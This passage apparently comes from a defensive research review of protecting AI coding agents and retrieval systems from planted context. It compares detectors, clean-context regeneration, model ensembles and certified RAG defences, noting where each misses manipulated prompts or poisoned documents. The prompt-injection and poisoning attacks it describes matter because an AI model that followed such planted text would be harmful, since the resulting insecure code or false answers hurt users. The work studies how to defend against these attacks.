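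None of these experiments tested whether a planted file would mislead the reviewer as well as the writer. A developer could avoid the risk by showing the reviewer only the new code, but then the reviewer couldn't tell whether another part of the project already checks the data.

### A detector with two layers

In June 2026, Del Orbe and colleagues published a detector that examines both the prompt and the resulting code. They tested it on 560 trials from their experiment with older models, such as GPT-4.

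| Check | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious wording in the prompt | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Position of that wording | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Conflict with security requirements | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Statistically unusual text | 41.7% | 2.3% |
| **All prompt checks** | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Difference from code written with a clean prompt | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| Static analysis | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Known insecure patterns | 38.7% | 0.0% |
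| Taint analysis | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| **All code checks** | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| **Both layers** | 89.1% | 0.3% |

The two layers complement each other well. Together they caught 89.1 percent of cases, close to the 91.4 percent (1 − 0.267 × 0.322) they would catch if they missed cases independently.

The test is weak evidence about benign-seeming context, however, because the manipulated prompts were a mixture of explicit instructions, insecure examples and subtle cues, and the paper gives no separate detection rate for the cues. If each kind made up a third of the manipulated prompts, the prompt layer could have reached 73.3 percent by catching every instruction and example but only a fifth of the cues. Even the cues often suggested skipping a check. A search for suspicious wording would have much less to detect in a file where only the variables had been renamed.

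The code layer's result may also be too favourable, because the layer uses some of the same checks that determined which programs counted as vulnerable. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since a rate of 0.3 percent in a test set of 560 can only mean a single false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of almost 2 percent. Even at 0.3 percent, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct if one prompt in 1,000 were manipulated.

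### Regenerating the code without the suspect context

If a developer suspects a file, they can regenerate the code with and without it, as investigators do to trace a flaw. By the sample-size method used earlier, they would need roughly 70 generations of each version to tell the effect of suggestive names from that of random names, and about 39 to tell it from that of neutral names.

Someone or something also has to decide which of these programs are flawed. If a model checked them and caught 69.9 percent of the flaws without any false alarms, the comparison with random names would need about 109 generations of each version instead of 70. This much work may be reasonable in an audit after a serious flaw, but not every time an agent writes a function.

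Regenerating the code once from a clean context can still help in everyday use, because finding a flaw takes less evidence than proving what caused it. If the delivered code has a flaw that a clean context produces 11.8 percent of the time, the new version has an 88 percent chance of being free of it. A difference in behaviour between the two programs would give the developer a reason to look closer, though it wouldn't show that anyone had attacked the project.

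### Asking several models

An ensemble check gives the same task to several models and compares the results. Suppose that three models each write a flawed program 31 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.31² × 0.69 + 0.31³ ≈ 0.23

A majority vote therefore reduces the flaw rate only from 31 to 23 percent. But all three programs are flawed only 0.31³, or about 3 percent, of the time. If the developer investigates every disagreement, only flaws that all three programs share escape. If a given model's program is flawed, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the other two is sound and the disagreement exposes the flaw.

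This method requires many investigations, because at these rates the programs would disagree on 64 percent of tasks. If each model erred only 5 percent of the time, the programs would disagree on 14 percent.

Voting can make the result worse. If two thirds of the programs are insecure, as in the best case in the test by Wu and colleagues, a majority of three independent programs would be insecure 74 percent of the time. All three would be insecure only 30 percent of the time, so disagreement would still expose a flaw in most of the cases where the majority is insecure.

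In practice, some tasks are likely to mislead every model. The table covers the case where each model still has a 31 percent error rate, but all three fail on a certain share of tasks and make independent errors on the rest.

| Tasks that defeat all three models | Majority wrong | All three wrong | One model's flaws that a disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 3% | 90% |
| 20% | 24% | 20% | 35% |
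| 25% | 26% | 25% | 19% |
| 31% | 31% | 31% | 0% |

Shared errors reduce the already small benefit of voting, but they weaken the search for disagreements far more. An attacker whose planted context works on more than one model would add to these errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Engineers tried this approach long before language models, under the name N-version programming. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and a vote among the programs decided the output. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

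In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five agent systems. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric error, even when different agents had written them in different programming languages. A few of the other faults were missing checks on whether a rule applied.

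Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so voting helps much less if the developer would have rejected that program anyway. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced the number of failures only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

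A broader test used 224 programming problems and twelve models, most of them small or from 2025 and earlier. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) report that voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if errors were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

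Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. On edge cases, 71.8 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 65.9 percent on ordinary inputs. A missing safety check usually matters only for unusual input, so the edge-case figure is probably the better guide to security flaws.

There is less direct evidence on security. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) gave three models identical requests for small automation tools. For example, every program for sending email let an attacker insert commands into the message template. Only three of the vulnerabilities in the experiment were unique to one model, so an ensemble of these models would have agreed on most of the flaws.

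Better models may not solve this problem. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even after allowing for which company had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

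### Comparing what programs do

An ensemble check on code has to compare how the programs behave, because two correct programs can look completely different and a secure greeting function may differ from an insecure one by a single word. Del Orbe and colleagues compared the text of each program with a clean version by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. This check detected 51.3 percent of cases, but a small, dangerous omission could fall below its threshold.

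*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) adds differential analysis, in which a tool searches for inputs that make two programs produce different results. In one example, the tool compared an incorrect search program with two correct ones, one using a loop and the other a function that calls itself. It found two inputs on which the incorrect program differed from both correct ones, and none on which the correct ones differed from each other.

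The main advantage of this method over an ordinary test is that the developer doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. But the tool has to try the right inputs. Both greeting functions produce the same page for the name "Maria", and only a name with special characters reveals the difference. Whole applications are harder to compare than single functions, because two sound versions may store data or word their error messages differently, and the developer would have to dismiss those differences by hand.

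### Separating the sources

An ensemble can also use one model several times and give it different sources each time. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method of this kind for systems that retrieve documents to answer a question. The system divides the documents into groups, usually of one document each, and has the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers to limit any one group's influence. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. For longer answers, it keeps only keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, or combines the model's predictions one token at a time.

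This design allows a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that an attacker can't change the answer to a particular question. Suppose the system retrieves ten documents and an attacker controls one of them. If the other nine produce six votes for the right answer and three for a wrong one, the attacker can raise the wrong answer to only four votes, so the result can't change. If they split five to four, the attacker could force a tie, so there is no certificate. In general, a certificate requires the right answer's lead among the documents the attacker doesn't control to be larger than the number the attacker does control.

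Unlike a detector, the certificate does not depend on what the planted document looks like, so it holds for both an explicit instruction and text that no reviewer would question. With Mistral-7B, an older and small model, and one in ten documents corrupted, RobustRAG could certify correct answers to 71 percent of multiple-choice questions and 38 percent of short-answer questions in the test sets. It could certify no answers when half of the documents were corrupted.

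The loss in accuracy depends on the task. Xiang and colleagues found little or no loss on most question-answering tests, but the quality score for short biographies written by Mistral-7B fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2, depending on how the system combined the answers. Answering from each document separately also makes it harder to combine facts from several documents. The method took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

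*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduced this loss by selecting documents instead of combining answers. It also answers from each document separately, but a smaller model then checks which answers contradict each other. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers are all compatible, preferring documents that the search engine ranked higher, and writes the final answer from that set. The table gives scores for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. The attack places an explicit instruction in the lowest-ranked one.

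| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 64 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 70 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 76 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance of selecting a malicious document approaches zero as the number of documents grows, but the theorem gives no figure for ten documents. Another assumption is that a malicious answer contradicts the honest ones. A tutorial that leaves out a safety check doesn't contradict one that includes it, so the system could treat the two as compatible.

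Two methods from 2026 continue this line of work. *RAGSentinel* (2026) reports that, on one test, planted false documents succeeded 3 percent of the time against its defence, 6 percent against RobustRAG and 38 percent with no defence. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the documents into many small subsets, converts each subset into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and chooses a subset close to most of the others. The method requires more than half of the subsets to be free of planted documents. With ten documents in subsets of two, it can tolerate two planted documents, which leave 28 of the 45 subsets clean, but not three, which leave only 21.

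The certificate in *PRA-RAG* limits how far an attacker can shift the meaning of the selected text, measured as a distance between the lists of numbers that represent that meaning. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For code, even a tight limit might not help, because removing one safety check can change the measured meaning very little.

All of these tests used questions or biographies, for which several documents can each supply an answer. Project files are seldom interchangeable. One file may define the database and another the login rules, and a model that saw only one couldn't write a function that needs both. In *NameTrap*, the agent has to complete the attacker's file itself, so no other sources can outvote it. The methods better suit an assistant that retrieves several independent examples of the same technique, such as different tutorials on building a web page. Even then, a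 vote would restore the missing conversion only if most of the tutorials included it.
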